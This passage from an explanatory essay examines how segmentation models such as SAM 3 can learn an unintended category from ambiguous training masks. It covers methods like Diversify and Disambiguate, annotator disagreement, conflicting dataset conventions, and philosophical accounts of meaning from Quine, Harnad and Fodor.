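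*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) derives a related limit for methods that compare data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to find features whose relation to the label stays the same across them. The limit depends on γ, a measure of how differently the environments change the misleading correlation. If γ is 0, it can be impossible to identify the right features even with unlimited data. If γ is above 0 and the changes are varied enough, the right features can be recovered. In one setting, the amount of data required grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. For the cat model, photographs from homes in twenty countries would not help with the front door if all were taken indoors.

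### Training several classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for training sets in which more than one feature predicts the labels perfectly. In its example, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could fit the labels by using either the animal or the ground. Ordinary training produces one of these classifiers without showing that the other exists. The method trains both, then uses a label for a cow in the desert to choose between them.

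The method requires a second collection of images, without labels, in which animal and ground don't always go together. A single network has several outputs, called heads, and each head acts as a classifier. Training adds three terms:

Total loss = Σ label loss + λ₁ Σ mutual information + λ₂ Σ balance loss

The label loss makes every head fit the labeled images. Mutual information measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's. Lowering it on the unlabeled images makes the heads' predictions more independent. The balance loss keeps a head from giving every unlabeled image the same label, and the two λs set the weights of the mutual information and balance terms.

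Suppose the unlabeled images show cows and camels on grass and sand, with all four combinations equally common. If one head classifies by the animal and another by the ground, they agree on half the images. Knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is 0. Two heads that both classify by the animal have a mutual information of ln 2, about 0.69.

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features. One head could classify the unlabeled images by the animal, and another could use the same feature but give the opposite answer every time. Their mutual information would still be 0.69, so the method penalizes this pair as heavily as two identical heads.

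After training, the method ranks the unlabeled images by how much the heads disagree. A person labels a few images from the top of the list, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. By default, Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels.

On a version of the bird data with no counterexamples, the method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble, in which the classifiers train independently, reached 34.8%, and only 36.0% with the same help from new labels. Labels can be used to choose between classifiers only if one of them follows the intended rule, and independent training had apparently produced several that relied on the background.

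Another experiment joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that in training a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The vehicle was the intended category. Existing methods did no better than guessing on images that broke this pairing, while the new method got over 75% right. In this test, one new label was enough to choose the new method's better head.

The method did less well on a dataset of celebrity faces with the usual, incomplete correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when its designers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6% without them. All these tests used one label per image, so they don't show how well the approach would work for masks.

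A team can also choose a head without labeling any new images by using Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that influenced a prediction. On a training image of a digit and a car, both heads gave the correct label, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the car. Someone who knew that the category was the vehicle could pick the right head from that one image.

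The choice of unlabeled images strongly affects which features can be told apart. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong, who was working on a similar approach at the company Aligned AI, gives an example in which each training image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. A person sees two possible cues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero would also work, as would hundreds of other pieces. If the unlabeled images include a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits indicate different labels, while images of digits made from the left half of one digit and the right half of another create conflicts between other features.

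For the cat model, unlabeled photographs of lawns could expose the rule that switches to dogs outdoors, but not one that switches to dogs only in the street. To expose that rule, the team has to collect photographs of the street, which requires some idea of where the model will be used.

*REALITrees* (2026) tries to find the rivals more systematically. It notes that most methods create a varied committee of models by training them on random resamples of the data, which can miss plausible alternatives. It instead lists every decision tree that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. Such a list is feasible for small trees, since a decision tree is a series of simple questions, but not for a network with 100 million weights.

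### Asking which rule was meant

If a system can detect that several rules fit its training data, it could ask a person which one they meant. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this detection problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). One approach they discuss is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps a set of rules that fit everything so far. It answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person and discards the rules that got the case wrong.

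If the person answers correctly and the set contains the right rule, this learner never gives a wrong answer. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with four rules needs at most three questions. For 2^100 rules, this limit is too large to be useful, and Taylor and colleagues say that efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules.

A good choice of question can eliminate several rules at once. Here are four rules that give the same masks indoors, with the masks they would give for two outdoor photographs:

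| Rule | Cat and dog on a lawn | Cat alone on a lawn |
|---|---|---|
| All cats | Cat | Cat |
| Indoor cats and outdoor dogs | Dog | Nothing |
| Indoor cats only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Indoor cats, and all cats and dogs outdoors | Both | Cat |

If an annotator marks the cat in the first photograph, only the rule "all cats" remains, whereas marking the cat in the second leaves two rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proposes a strategy of this kind for systems that combine networks with logical rules, requesting at each step the label that would eliminate the most shortcuts. The paper estimates that random selection needs more labels as informative examples become rarer. But the learner must already have the competing rules to recognize an informative photograph.

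In one version of the best-known story about a network that learned the wrong category, the US Army trained a network to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and the network had learned to detect brightness.

There is no good evidence that the tank story is true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions, in which the network learned the weather, the angle of the shadows or a difference in how the film was developed. It finds no primary source and concludes that the story is probably a legend, which may have grown out of a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* reproduces part of a version printed in 1992, which was about woods with and without tanks and already called the story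 a "legend". Taylor and colleagues cite the 1992 version but describe a network that had to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones.

We can still use the story as a thought experiment. Suppose that the photographs with tanks are the bright ones and that the learner has only considered rules about brightness. It is unsure where to put the threshold, so it generates images of medium brightness, perhaps plain gray squares, and asks the user about them. The user says that they contain no tanks, and the learner raises its threshold. It can repeat this until the threshold is very precise without ever asking about a tank on a dark day, because a dark photograph is an easy case for a learner that goes by brightness.

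*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) finds the same weakness in methods that select the examples a model is least certain about for labelling. It uses a toy problem with one feature that determines the label and another that usually accompanies it. If the model learns the accompanying feature, it can be confident and wrong on examples where the two features point to different labels, so the method skips the examples whose labels would be most useful.

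Uncertainty worked better as a warning sign for Achara and colleagues. They calculated how evenly a network's probabilities were split between the two animals and averaged this over the pixels it marked as an animal. Label flips were concentrated in the images with the highest averages. However, these networks had trained on at least some counterexamples, which may have made them less certain about unusual pairings. A network trained without counterexamples might not show this uncertainty.

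The opposite problem is a learner that considers too many rules. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns from labeled examples which outcomes people value. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and the programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy-looking figures need to have brains. A cat model could similarly ask about wall colors, camera heights and lamps before asking about the front door.

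People would guess that the front door matters more than the color of the walls. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people might guess this too. It would be using knowledge of what people care about, which it could not get from the indoor masks alone.

### Drawing a narrow boundary

Another proposal is meant to avoid having to think of every rival in advance. A conservative learner looks for a rule that is reasonably simple and also includes as little as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article about AI alignment, illustrates this with a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits these examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and covers far fewer cases, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" covers fewer still.

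The intended use is in systems that make things. Arbital's example is a machine that has seen five burritos and five other objects, and must now make a burrito that is safe to eat. None of the other objects was a poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups may not exclude poisoned burritos. A narrow rule might exclude them anyway, because all five burritos were safe. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that differs in some details from the first five.

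In the discussion below the article, one commenter suggests that this amounts to a large penalty for false positives. However large, such a penalty would not help the cat model choose between "all cats" and "indoor cats and outdoor dogs", because neither rule produces false positives on the indoor photographs. A conservative learner has to compare how much each rule would include in unlabeled images.

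Such a comparison may not favor the intended rule either. If the dog on the lawn covers more pixels than the cat, a conservative learner would prefer "all cats" to "indoor cats and outdoor dogs", because "all cats" includes less. If the dog were farther away and looked smaller than the cat, the learner would prefer "indoor cats and outdoor dogs". In both cases, it would prefer "indoor cats only" to either rule, because "indoor cats only" marks nothing in either photograph, even though it misses every outdoor cat.

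To learn a narrow rule that excludes poison, a learner must also be able to represent the difference between the five safe burritos and a poisoned one. According to Arbital, photographs may not be enough for this, since a safe burrito and a poisonous one can look identical. The rule would have to cover the burritos themselves and not just their images. But a segmentation model that has only the image must give the same mask to any two scenes that produce the same image.

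Whether a narrow boundary is cautious also depends on how the system uses it. If a machine has to make something edible, a category of "edible" that is too narrow mostly means missing some good recipes. If a vehicle has to stop for persons, a narrow category of "person" is dangerous because it might leave out a worker under a tarpaulin. A cautious vehicle would stop if any of the rules for identifying persons that fit its training data marked one. It would then stop more often than necessary, and it would still hit the worker if none of the rules it had considered covered someone under a tarpaulin.

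## Disagreement about what a mask should cover

The comparison between "all cats" and "indoor cats and outdoor dogs" depends on every training image having one correct mask. If so, human masks determine which pixels belong to a category in the training images, even if they don't determine this for other images. The assumption is nearly true for a cat on a sofa but less true for a mirror, because one annotator may include the frame and another may leave it out.

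### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", then points at more rabbits to check whether speakers agree. But "gavagai" might instead mean "undetached rabbit parts" (parts still attached to a rabbit) or "rabbit stage" (a rabbit during one brief stretch of time). Whenever she points at a rabbit, she also points at its parts and one of its stages, so speakers would agree in the same situations whichever meaning they had in mind.

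A mask is more precise than a pointing finger because it shows where the thing ends. If a rabbit covers 20,000 pixels and its paw covers 600, a mask of the paw has an IoU of 0.03 with a mask of the rabbit, so one photograph is enough to exclude "paw" as the category's meaning. But a mask of all the rabbit's attached parts, or of the momentary stage of the rabbit being photographed, would have an IoU of 1 with the rabbit's mask in any photograph.

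Separate masks for individual objects do not settle whether "rabbit" means rabbits, attached rabbit parts or rabbit stages, and neither do identities tracked through video. A rabbit is one thing with many parts, but we can read its one mask as marking one complete set of attached parts. When SAM 3 gives a rabbit the same identity throughout a clip, we can take that identity as a link between the stages of a single rabbit. Quine considered a similar test, in which a linguist asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. She would first have to translate "the same", and she could adjust that translation to preserve any of the three meanings.

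Quine concluded that no fact makes one of these translations the right one. This is indeterminacy, which is stronger than underdetermination. The choice between the two cat rules is only underdetermined, because the rules give different masks for a lawn and the people who set the task can say which they meant. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" always give the same mask, so they are not rival rules. Even if Quine was right about translation, the indeterminacy does no harm in segmentation, because a vehicle would stop for the same people whether its category was "person" or "undetached person parts".

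Whether a mirror's mask should include the frame is a more practical problem. The people who set the task may never have thought about frames. If so, their intentions don't settle which mask is right until they decide.

### One click, several masks

Meta's first Segment Anything model, released in 2023, takes a click as its prompt, whereas SAM 3 takes a phrase. A user who clicks on a shirt might want the shirt or the person wearing it. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Segment Anything* that, for such a click, a model with a single output averages the valid masks.

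This follows from the loss. Suppose half the training masks for such clicks cover the shirt and half cover the whole person. If the model gives a pixel on the trousers probability p of being in the mask, the expected cross-entropy is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The model would give the shirt a probability near 1 and the rest of the person about 0.5, which matches neither mask.

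To avoid this, the model produces three masks for each click. Three are usually enough because nested objects are rarely more than three deep (a whole, a part and a subpart). Training uses only the lowest of the three losses. If they are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, training lowers the 0.2 and ignores the others, so it doesn't penalize the model for also proposing an object that the annotator did not choose. The model ranks its masks by estimating the IoU of each.

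Mintun and colleagues tested the model on 23 datasets with one click per object. Its top-ranked mask beat the strongest earlier method on 16 of them. When they instead scored whichever of its three masks best matched the human one, the model won on all 23. The second comparison favors the model because it got three attempts and the earlier method got one. But people who rated the masks for quality also preferred the new model, including on datasets where its automatic score was lower. Some of its apparent errors were therefore good masks of a different object.

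Three masks can still be too few to cover what a user might want. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a click on dead tissue inside a brain tumor. The user might want that tissue, the tumor, one hemisphere, the whole brain or the whole head. In an example from *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024), the user wants only the skin of a face, but even the mask for the whole face includes the hair. That paper's proposed remedy is further training on the kind of mask the user wants.

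### Phrases with more than one reading

A phrase can be as ambiguous as a click, and Carion and colleagues list several reasons for this in SAM 3's task. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device, "cozy" depends on taste, and "brand identity" may not refer to anything visible. Even when a word's meaning is clear, its boundary may not be, as when annotators must decide whether "mirror" includes the frame. Blur or an object in front can also hide where something ends. Makers of datasets with fixed lists of categories reduced such problems by choosing the categories carefully and defining each one.

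When SAM 3 was trained without special treatment of ambiguity, it often returned several conflicting interpretations at once, for the same reason that a model with a single output averages the masks for a shirt and the person wearing it.

The team therefore added an ambiguity module with two "experts", networks that train in parallel. Only the expert with the lower loss learns from each example, so the two can specialize in different readings. For the phrase "large circular shape", the experts picked out different things in the same image. When someone uses the model, there is no human mask to compare the experts against, so a small classifier trained on which expert did better predicts which one is right. The module changes the scores for whether each candidate object matches the phrase, but not the masks themselves.

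With the module, the model produced 15% fewer overlapping objects. Carion and colleagues detect these by dividing the area two masks share by the area of the smaller one. A 2,000-pixel tire on a 40,000-pixel bicycle has an IoU of only 0.05 with the bicycle, but it scores 1 on this measure because its mask lies entirely inside the bicycle's.

The classifier predicts which reading annotators would have used. A user who wants a less common reading has to choose a clearer phrase. Adding a box doesn't always help. If the phrase is "fish" and the user draws a box around a tail, the two prompts define different categories and the model's behavior is undefined.

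### How far annotators agree

Carion and colleagues measured human agreement on the Gold part of SAM 3's benchmark, where three annotators worked independently on each image and phrase. They used the benchmark's main score, cgF1 (classification-gated F1), which multiplies a score for presence by a score for localization:

cgF1 = 100 × presence × localization

The presence score asks only whether the phrase applies to anything in the image. It is a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing:

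MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "present" and "absent" answers, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. If the object is in 20 of 100 images, and someone finds it in 18 of them but also reports it in 2 of the other 80, the score is (18 × 78 − 2 × 2) / 1,600, or 0.875.

The localization score uses only images where the phrase applies. It pairs the objects in two sets of masks and counts a pair as a match if its IoU reaches a threshold:

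F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of matched objects, and FP and FN are the numbers of unmatched objects in the predicted and reference sets. If one annotator marks five pieces of broccoli, another marks four, and three pairs match, F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. The benchmark pools the counts over all images and averages the resulting F1 over its ten IoU thresholds.

People scored 72.8 on cgF1, with 0.94 for presence and 77.0 out of 100 for localization. At face value, they disagree more about which pixels and objects to include than about whether the object is present. In Carion and colleagues' examples, annotators marked different numbers of houses, pieces of broccoli and swim fins, though they also disagreed about whether "Jeep" applied.

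These figures are an upper estimate, because the team used the two annotators who agreed best on each image and phrase. Of any three people who answer yes or no, at least two must agree, so this choice almost guarantees agreement about presence. The team also compared random pairs on the part of the test set with three annotations:

| Annotators compared | Presence | Localization | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
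| Best-agreeing pair | 0.99 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Random pair | 0.87 | 63.4 | 55.5 |

The presence score for the full test set is lower than 0.99 because it also covers many hard negatives. The team had only one label for each of these, so it collected second opinions on about a thousand image-phrase pairs in each of seven domains and extrapolated from those.

Random pairs also score higher on presence than on localization. But the two scores use different scales, and localization also drops when annotators mean the same object but draw its border differently. Mintun and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 0.85–0.91 for the IoU between annotators' masks. Two masks with an IoU of 0.88 match at eight of the ten thresholds and fail at 0.90 and 0.95. If every pair of masks had this IoU, localization would be 80 even if annotators agreed completely about the objects. Differences in drawing borders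 could therefore explain most of the shortfall for the best pairs, but probably not the score of 63.4 for random pairs.

SAM 3's masks are also scored against whichever of the three annotations they match best. This is fair to a model that chooses a valid reading, but a model could include the mirror's frame in one image and omit it in the next without losing points, as long as at least one annotator made the same choice in each image. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model follows one consistent rule.

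People also disagree when they check finished masks. Carion and colleagues found that one person's verdict on a mask matched the majority verdict of other people 75% of the time. The language model they had trained on human verdicts matched the majority 77.7% of the time.

In the formula for expected loss, M(x) stood for the one human mask of an image. With several annotators, M(x) depends on who drew the mask, and no prediction can match all the masks if they differ. The two cat rules still have equal loss on indoor photographs, whichever annotator's mask is used, because they give the same predictions there. But a "perfect match" has to mean a match with one annotator's mask or with one agreed convention.

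### Datasets with different conventions

Some differences come from the rules that annotators follow. In COCO and ADE20K, a cyclist is a "person". Mapillary, a collection of street scenes, has separate categories for bicyclists, motorcyclists and other riders, while Cityscapes has a single category, "rider". Even if the masks in both datasets were flawless, a vehicle that stops only for a "person" would stop for a cyclist under COCO's convention but not under Mapillary's.

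Annotators also need a convention for whether a car's mask includes the street visible through its windows, and whether a tree's mask includes the sky between its leaves. Sometimes the convention follows from how the masks are drawn. Masks in LVIS, a dataset with more than a thousand categories, are simple polygons without holes, so a mask of a ladder also covers whatever is visible between the rungs.

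Models can learn these habits. Mintun and colleagues compared their Segment Anything model with ViTDet, which had been trained on the datasets used in the test, giving both models the same boxes around objects. ViTDet scored higher on COCO, with an average precision of 51.0 against 46.5, but people rated Segment Anything's masks higher. Mintun and colleagues suspect that ViTDet had learned the peculiarities of COCO's masks. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (2026) reports cases in which SAM 3's masks follow an object's edges more closely than the dataset's own annotations, but gives no count.

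Conflicting conventions become a practical problem when a team combines datasets. *MSeg* (Lambert, Liu and colleagues, 2021) merged seven datasets, which together had 316 categories after the team joined those with synonymous names. The team reduced these to 194 by merging some categories and splitting others. To split "person", for example, workers had to decide which existing masks showed riders. In all, workers relabeled 221,323 masks, which took more than 1.34 years of combined effort.

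The team then tested three versions on datasets that the models had not trained on. The scores are average IoU over categories, in percent.

| Test dataset | Simple merge | Unified categories | Unified and relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 17.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| Pascal Context | 19.4 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| CamVid | 56.3 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| WildDash | 55.9 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| KITTI | 61.6 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
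| ScanNet | 45.6 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 33.1 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Unifying the categories helped on five of the six datasets. The harmonic mean exaggerates the gain because two very low scores in the first column pull that column's mean down. Some of those low scores may also come from the test, which gave the simple merge credit for a category only if the names matched exactly. Relabeling added much less, and most of its benefit was on ScanNet's indoor scenes.

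Later work has tried to reduce this relabeling. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021) keeps the original annotations and allows categories to overlap, which preserves 100 categories that MSeg had to omit. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) addresses the same problem for models that draw boxes around objects. It notes that Cityscapes, Waymo and nuImages label road scenes differently, and it converts the labels of other datasets to the conventions of a target dataset. This raised average precision by 4.2 points in one setting and 4.8 in another. Because the team chooses the target, the method doesn't need to determine which dataset is right about "person".

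### Whether written guidelines fix the meaning

A team might reply that masks don't have to convey the whole meaning of a category, because the written guidelines do. This is a good reply to many of the disagreements above. The instruction "include the frame of a mirror" settles a question that any number of masks of frameless mirrors would leave open, and it also applies to mirrors nobody has photographed yet. For a category like "rider", the dataset's makers can decide whom it covers, although such conventions are awkward for anyone who hopes that categories exist independently of human decisions.

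But annotators have to interpret the guidelines too. If the rule is that a person riding a bicycle is a rider, they have to decide whether it covers someone waiting at a red light with one foot on the ground, or a toddler in a child seat. The team could define a rider as anyone whose weight rests on the bicycle, but the cyclist at the light is still a difficult case. Each sentence added to the guidelines leaves fewer cases open, and those that remain are usually rarer. Long guidelines may be precise enough for almost every use, but someone still has to judge how they apply to a new case.

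Even a clear definition may be impossible to apply to a photograph. Lambert and colleagues could ask workers to separate swivel chairs from other chairs, but not houses from other buildings, because a typical photograph doesn't show enough of the building. They checked workers using test questions with unambiguous answers, which is a way to identify careless workers but not to find out whether careful workers interpret a difficult case the same way.

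On indoor photographs, "mask every cat" and "mask every indoor cat" produce the same masks, so a model that learns only from the masks gets no evidence of which one the team meant, even if the guideline settles it. SAM 3's training is a partial exception because the language model that checks masks reads a condensed version of the guidelines with each image. However, only its verdicts enter the training data, and both guidelines would lead to the same verdict on an indoor photograph.

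## Whether linking words to images gives them meaning

Guidelines are written for annotators, but an open-vocabulary model also receives words. In training, it gets the word "cat" with each cat mask and learns to connect the two. This connection may not give the word its meaning, even though the training resembles a parent teaching a child the word by pointing at the family cat.

### Harnad's dictionary

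In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a symbol inside a system comes to be about something in the world. He illustrated it with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. A learner who knows no language looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings, and could memorize the whole dictionary without finding out which word means "cat". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use the example in *The Vector Grounding Problem* to show that the learner never gets from the strings to what they stand for.

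Harnad had in mind AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Such a program might store that cats are mammals and that mammals are animals, and conclude that cats are animals. People who read the conclusion think of cats, but nothing in the program connects the word "cats" to actual cats. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares such a program to a book, whose symbols have meaning for its readers but not for the book.

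Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses. An iconic representation copies the pattern an object makes on a sensory surface and lets a system judge how alike two inputs are. A categorical representation keeps only the features that help identify members of a category. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), neither kind is symbolic, but together they ground a basic set of symbols from which a system can build the rest. For instance, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls learning through the senses direct grounding and learning through words indirect grounding.

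Harnad expected neural networks to supply the categorical representations, and a segmentation model seems to do this. It takes a grid of pixels, discards most of the detail and marks the region that matches "cat". It can also handle combinations of words, such as "the striped red umbrella".

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's proposal only connects one representation with another. If the word "cat" gets its meaning from a visual representation, we still have to explain how the visual representation came to be about cats. They call the missing connection between a representation and a thing in the world referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects their account of how language models achieve referential grounding but agrees that it is the relevant kind of grounding.

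Even if linking a word to images connects it to the world, the link may not single out the intended category. Suppose one network follows the rule "all cats" and another follows "indoor cats and outdoor dogs". On indoor photographs, both connect the word "cat" with the same pixels, and both can find a "white cat". Each network meets Harnad's requirements, but with a different category. His proposal explains how a symbol could have some meaning, but we need further facts to say which one.

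Harnad also describes a test in which a robot has to match a person's abilities both in conversation and in dealing with the world. A robot that called dogs on lawns "cats" would fail it. But we would have to watch the robot outdoors to see it fail, and the indoor masks don't contain that evidence.

Another proposal uses the structure of a whole vocabulary instead of connecting words to images one at a time. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes this proposal, made by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and a vision model does the same for images. If the two sets of vectors have a similar geometry, a system could match words to images by their positions. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence of such a similarity between 12 language models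 trained only on text and 14 vision models trained only on images.

They think matching structure is not enough for reference, because such matches are easy to find. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are at distance 1 from each other and each is at distance 3 from "sofa", and the corresponding groups of images have the same distances. The correct pairing of words with images preserves every distance, but so does swapping cats and dogs. A large vocabulary has fewer symmetries like this, but the comparison is still between two sets of representations, and we have to explain what connects either set to the world.

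### Cats, or cats and small dogs at dusk

The simplest theory of how a symbol connects with the world is that it means whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in the 1980s why this doesn't work, and philosophers call the difficulty the disjunction problem. For a cat model, it runs as follows:

1. Cats cause the model to output "cat".
2. At dusk, small dogs sometimes cause the same output.
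3. We want to say that the model is wrong about the dogs.
4. But if the output means whatever causes it, it means "cat or small dog at dusk", and the model is right about the dogs.

On this theory, no symbol could ever be wrong. Taking the output to mean whatever it correlates with most reliably doesn't help either. Suppose the model outputs "cat" for 340 evening photographs, of which 300 show cats and 40 show small dogs. The output is correct 88% of the time if it means "cat", but every time if it means "cat or small dog that looks like a cat at dusk". A disjunction like this will always correlate more reliably with the output.

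In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a symbol gets its meaning from what it carries information about while someone is learning it. Later, other things may trigger the symbol by mistake. An engineer might apply the same idea to training and deployment. If only cats triggered an output in training, the output means "cat", and it is an error when a dog at dusk triggers it in deployment.

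Fodor replied that we also have to consider what would have happened during learning. If a small dog at dusk had appeared in the training images, the network might have responded to it just as it does now. In that case, its output never carried information about cats alone. We can answer that an annotator would have corrected the mistake, but this relies on the annotator's grasp of "cat", and the network never received the correction.

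Fodor's own solution is called asymmetric dependence. A small dog at dusk triggers the symbol only because it looks like a cat and cats trigger the symbol. If cats stopped triggering it, small dogs at dusk would stop too, but cats would still trigger it even if those dogs did not. The symbol therefore means "cat", because its connection with dogs depends on its connection with cats and not the reverse.

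Fodor's theory gives a sensible result for a network that follows "all cats" and sometimes mistakes a dog for one. In a network that follows "indoor cats and outdoor dogs", the output's connections to indoor cats and to outdoor dogs could be independent. Outdoor dogs would then trigger the output even if indoor cats did not, so on Fodor's theory the output would mean "indoor cat or outdoor dog". We might use the theory to work out what each network's output means, but only after we know how the network works inside, and the indoor masks are compatible with either network.

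### The animal, its surface or the image

The distance problem is how to decide which cause in a chain a word is about. Light reflects off the side of a cat that faces the camera and reaches a sensor, the camera records a grid of pixels, and the network turns the grid into a mask. The output correlates with the animal, with its visible surface and with the pattern in the image, so we can't tell from correlation alone which of them "cat" is about.

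The pattern in the image is most tightly connected to the output, because the image is all the model receives of the cat. But if "cat" just meant "a pattern that triggers this output", the model could never be wrong, which is the same difficulty as in the disjunction problem. Masking a lifelike toy cat may be correct if the category is a kind of pattern or visible surface, but it is an error if the category is the animal.

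One reply is that the model's output stays the same while the pattern changes. The model marks both a black cat seen from behind and a white cat seen from the front, though the two images have few pixel values in common. A natural explanation is that it responds to what the images share, which is a cat. This is a good reason to doubt that the category is any simple pattern, but the category could still be a long list of patterns, or the property of looking like a cat to an annotator.

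Stuart Armstrong gives an example where the difference between a thing and its image is especially important. Suppose we train a powerful AI system on videos of happy humans, hoping it will learn to make humans happy. The goal "make videos of happy humans" also fits the training data. A system with that goal could fill the world with videos and neglect the people.

Armstrong thinks it would already be a success if the system came up with both goals as candidates. It could then ask people which one they meant, or pursue a cautious mixture such as

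R = log(R₁) + log(R₂)

Let R₁ be the number of happy humans and R₂ the number of videos, and suppose the system can produce 100 items in total, each taking the same effort. The mixture is highest at 50 of each. Making 100 videos and no happy humans would be the worst choice, because the logarithm falls without limit as either number approaches 0. Half the effort goes into pointless videos, but the people are not neglected. This works only if the system has thought of the goal that involves people.

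As with the safe burritos, the category has to cover what causes the images, not the images themselves. Arbital also discusses an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. On a charitable reading, the system would learn to identify smiling faces in its surroundings, so pictures of smiles would not count. It might still make enormous numbers of tiny molecular smiley faces, if a simple rule that fits the training examples included them. The category would then still be wrong, even though it covers objects in the world rather than images.

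### What a label on finite data leaves open

*On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) gives a more formal account of how a label relates to a category. It distinguishes a finite dataset from a concept's efflux, the infinite set of all the data in which the concept could appear. We can think of the efflux of "cat" as every possible image of a cat. Two concepts with the same efflux are indistinguishable, but concepts with different effluxes can still agree on a dataset.

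They conclude that labeling a finite set of data is not enough to define a concept. In their example, an annotator labels a collection of images "kitchen", but the label could also stand for "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". The collection could exclude these other meanings only if its kitchens varied in every way kitchens can, including lighting, viewpoint, shape, material and even whether they are outdoors. They make this point in a footnote rather than as a theorem, but it follows directly from their definitions.

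In their terminology, a learner understands a concept if, after some finite number of examples, it settles on a correct rule for the whole efflux and never changes it. They use a result from 1967 by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, who studied a learner that works through a numbered list of rules. At each step, it adopts the earliest rule on the list that fits every example so far. Suppose the list begins like this:

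1. Indoor cats and outdoor dogs
2. Indoor cats only
3. All cats

A learner that sees only indoor photographs keeps rule 1 forever. If it sees a photograph of a cat and a dog on a lawn in which a human has masked the cat, it rejects rules 1 and 2 and moves to rule 3. No correctly labeled photograph of cats will make it change rules again, so it has understood the concept. The learner reaches the right rule only if that rule is on its list and it eventually receives examples that distinguish that rule from every earlier one. An indoor dataset doesn't provide those examples.

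If "all cats" had been at the top of the list, the learner would have been right from the start on the same evidence. An observer who sees only the learner's answers can't tell from any finite number of them whether it has reached the right rule, since its answer for the next image might be wrong. Achille and Soatto therefore argue that people generally need to keep checking whether a system has the right concept.

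They are more optimistic about physical objects if the learner can control what it observes. Their main concern is authentication, where an attacker might show a camera a fake image of a person. A system that learns only from data it is given must add each new kind of fake to its training set, so it lags behind the attacker. An active system could, in theory, connect a physical person with a digital identity after finitely many observations, although an outside user would still need continual reassurance that it had done so.

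Training on a fixed collection of masks is passive in this sense. Being able to move would help with the distance problem, because a robot that walked around a life-size photograph of a cat would soon find that the photograph was flat. But a robot that never left the house could examine every cat there from all sides and still not learn what its category includes on a lawn.

### What training selected for

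Teleosemantics tries to explain a state's meaning by the purpose the state acquired in its history. Its best-known defenders are Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and, in his later work, Dretske. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts to survive. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that certain neurons in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. If one of these neurons responds when there is no edge, it has failed at its function and misrepresents the world. Teleosemantics can therefore account for error, which the simple causal theory could not.

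Philosophers have argued for decades about how precise such functions are, usually with the example of a frog. Frogs snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving objects, such as pellets an experimenter throws past them. In the frog's natural environment, most of these objects are flies. We could say the signal in the frog's brain means "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "frog food".

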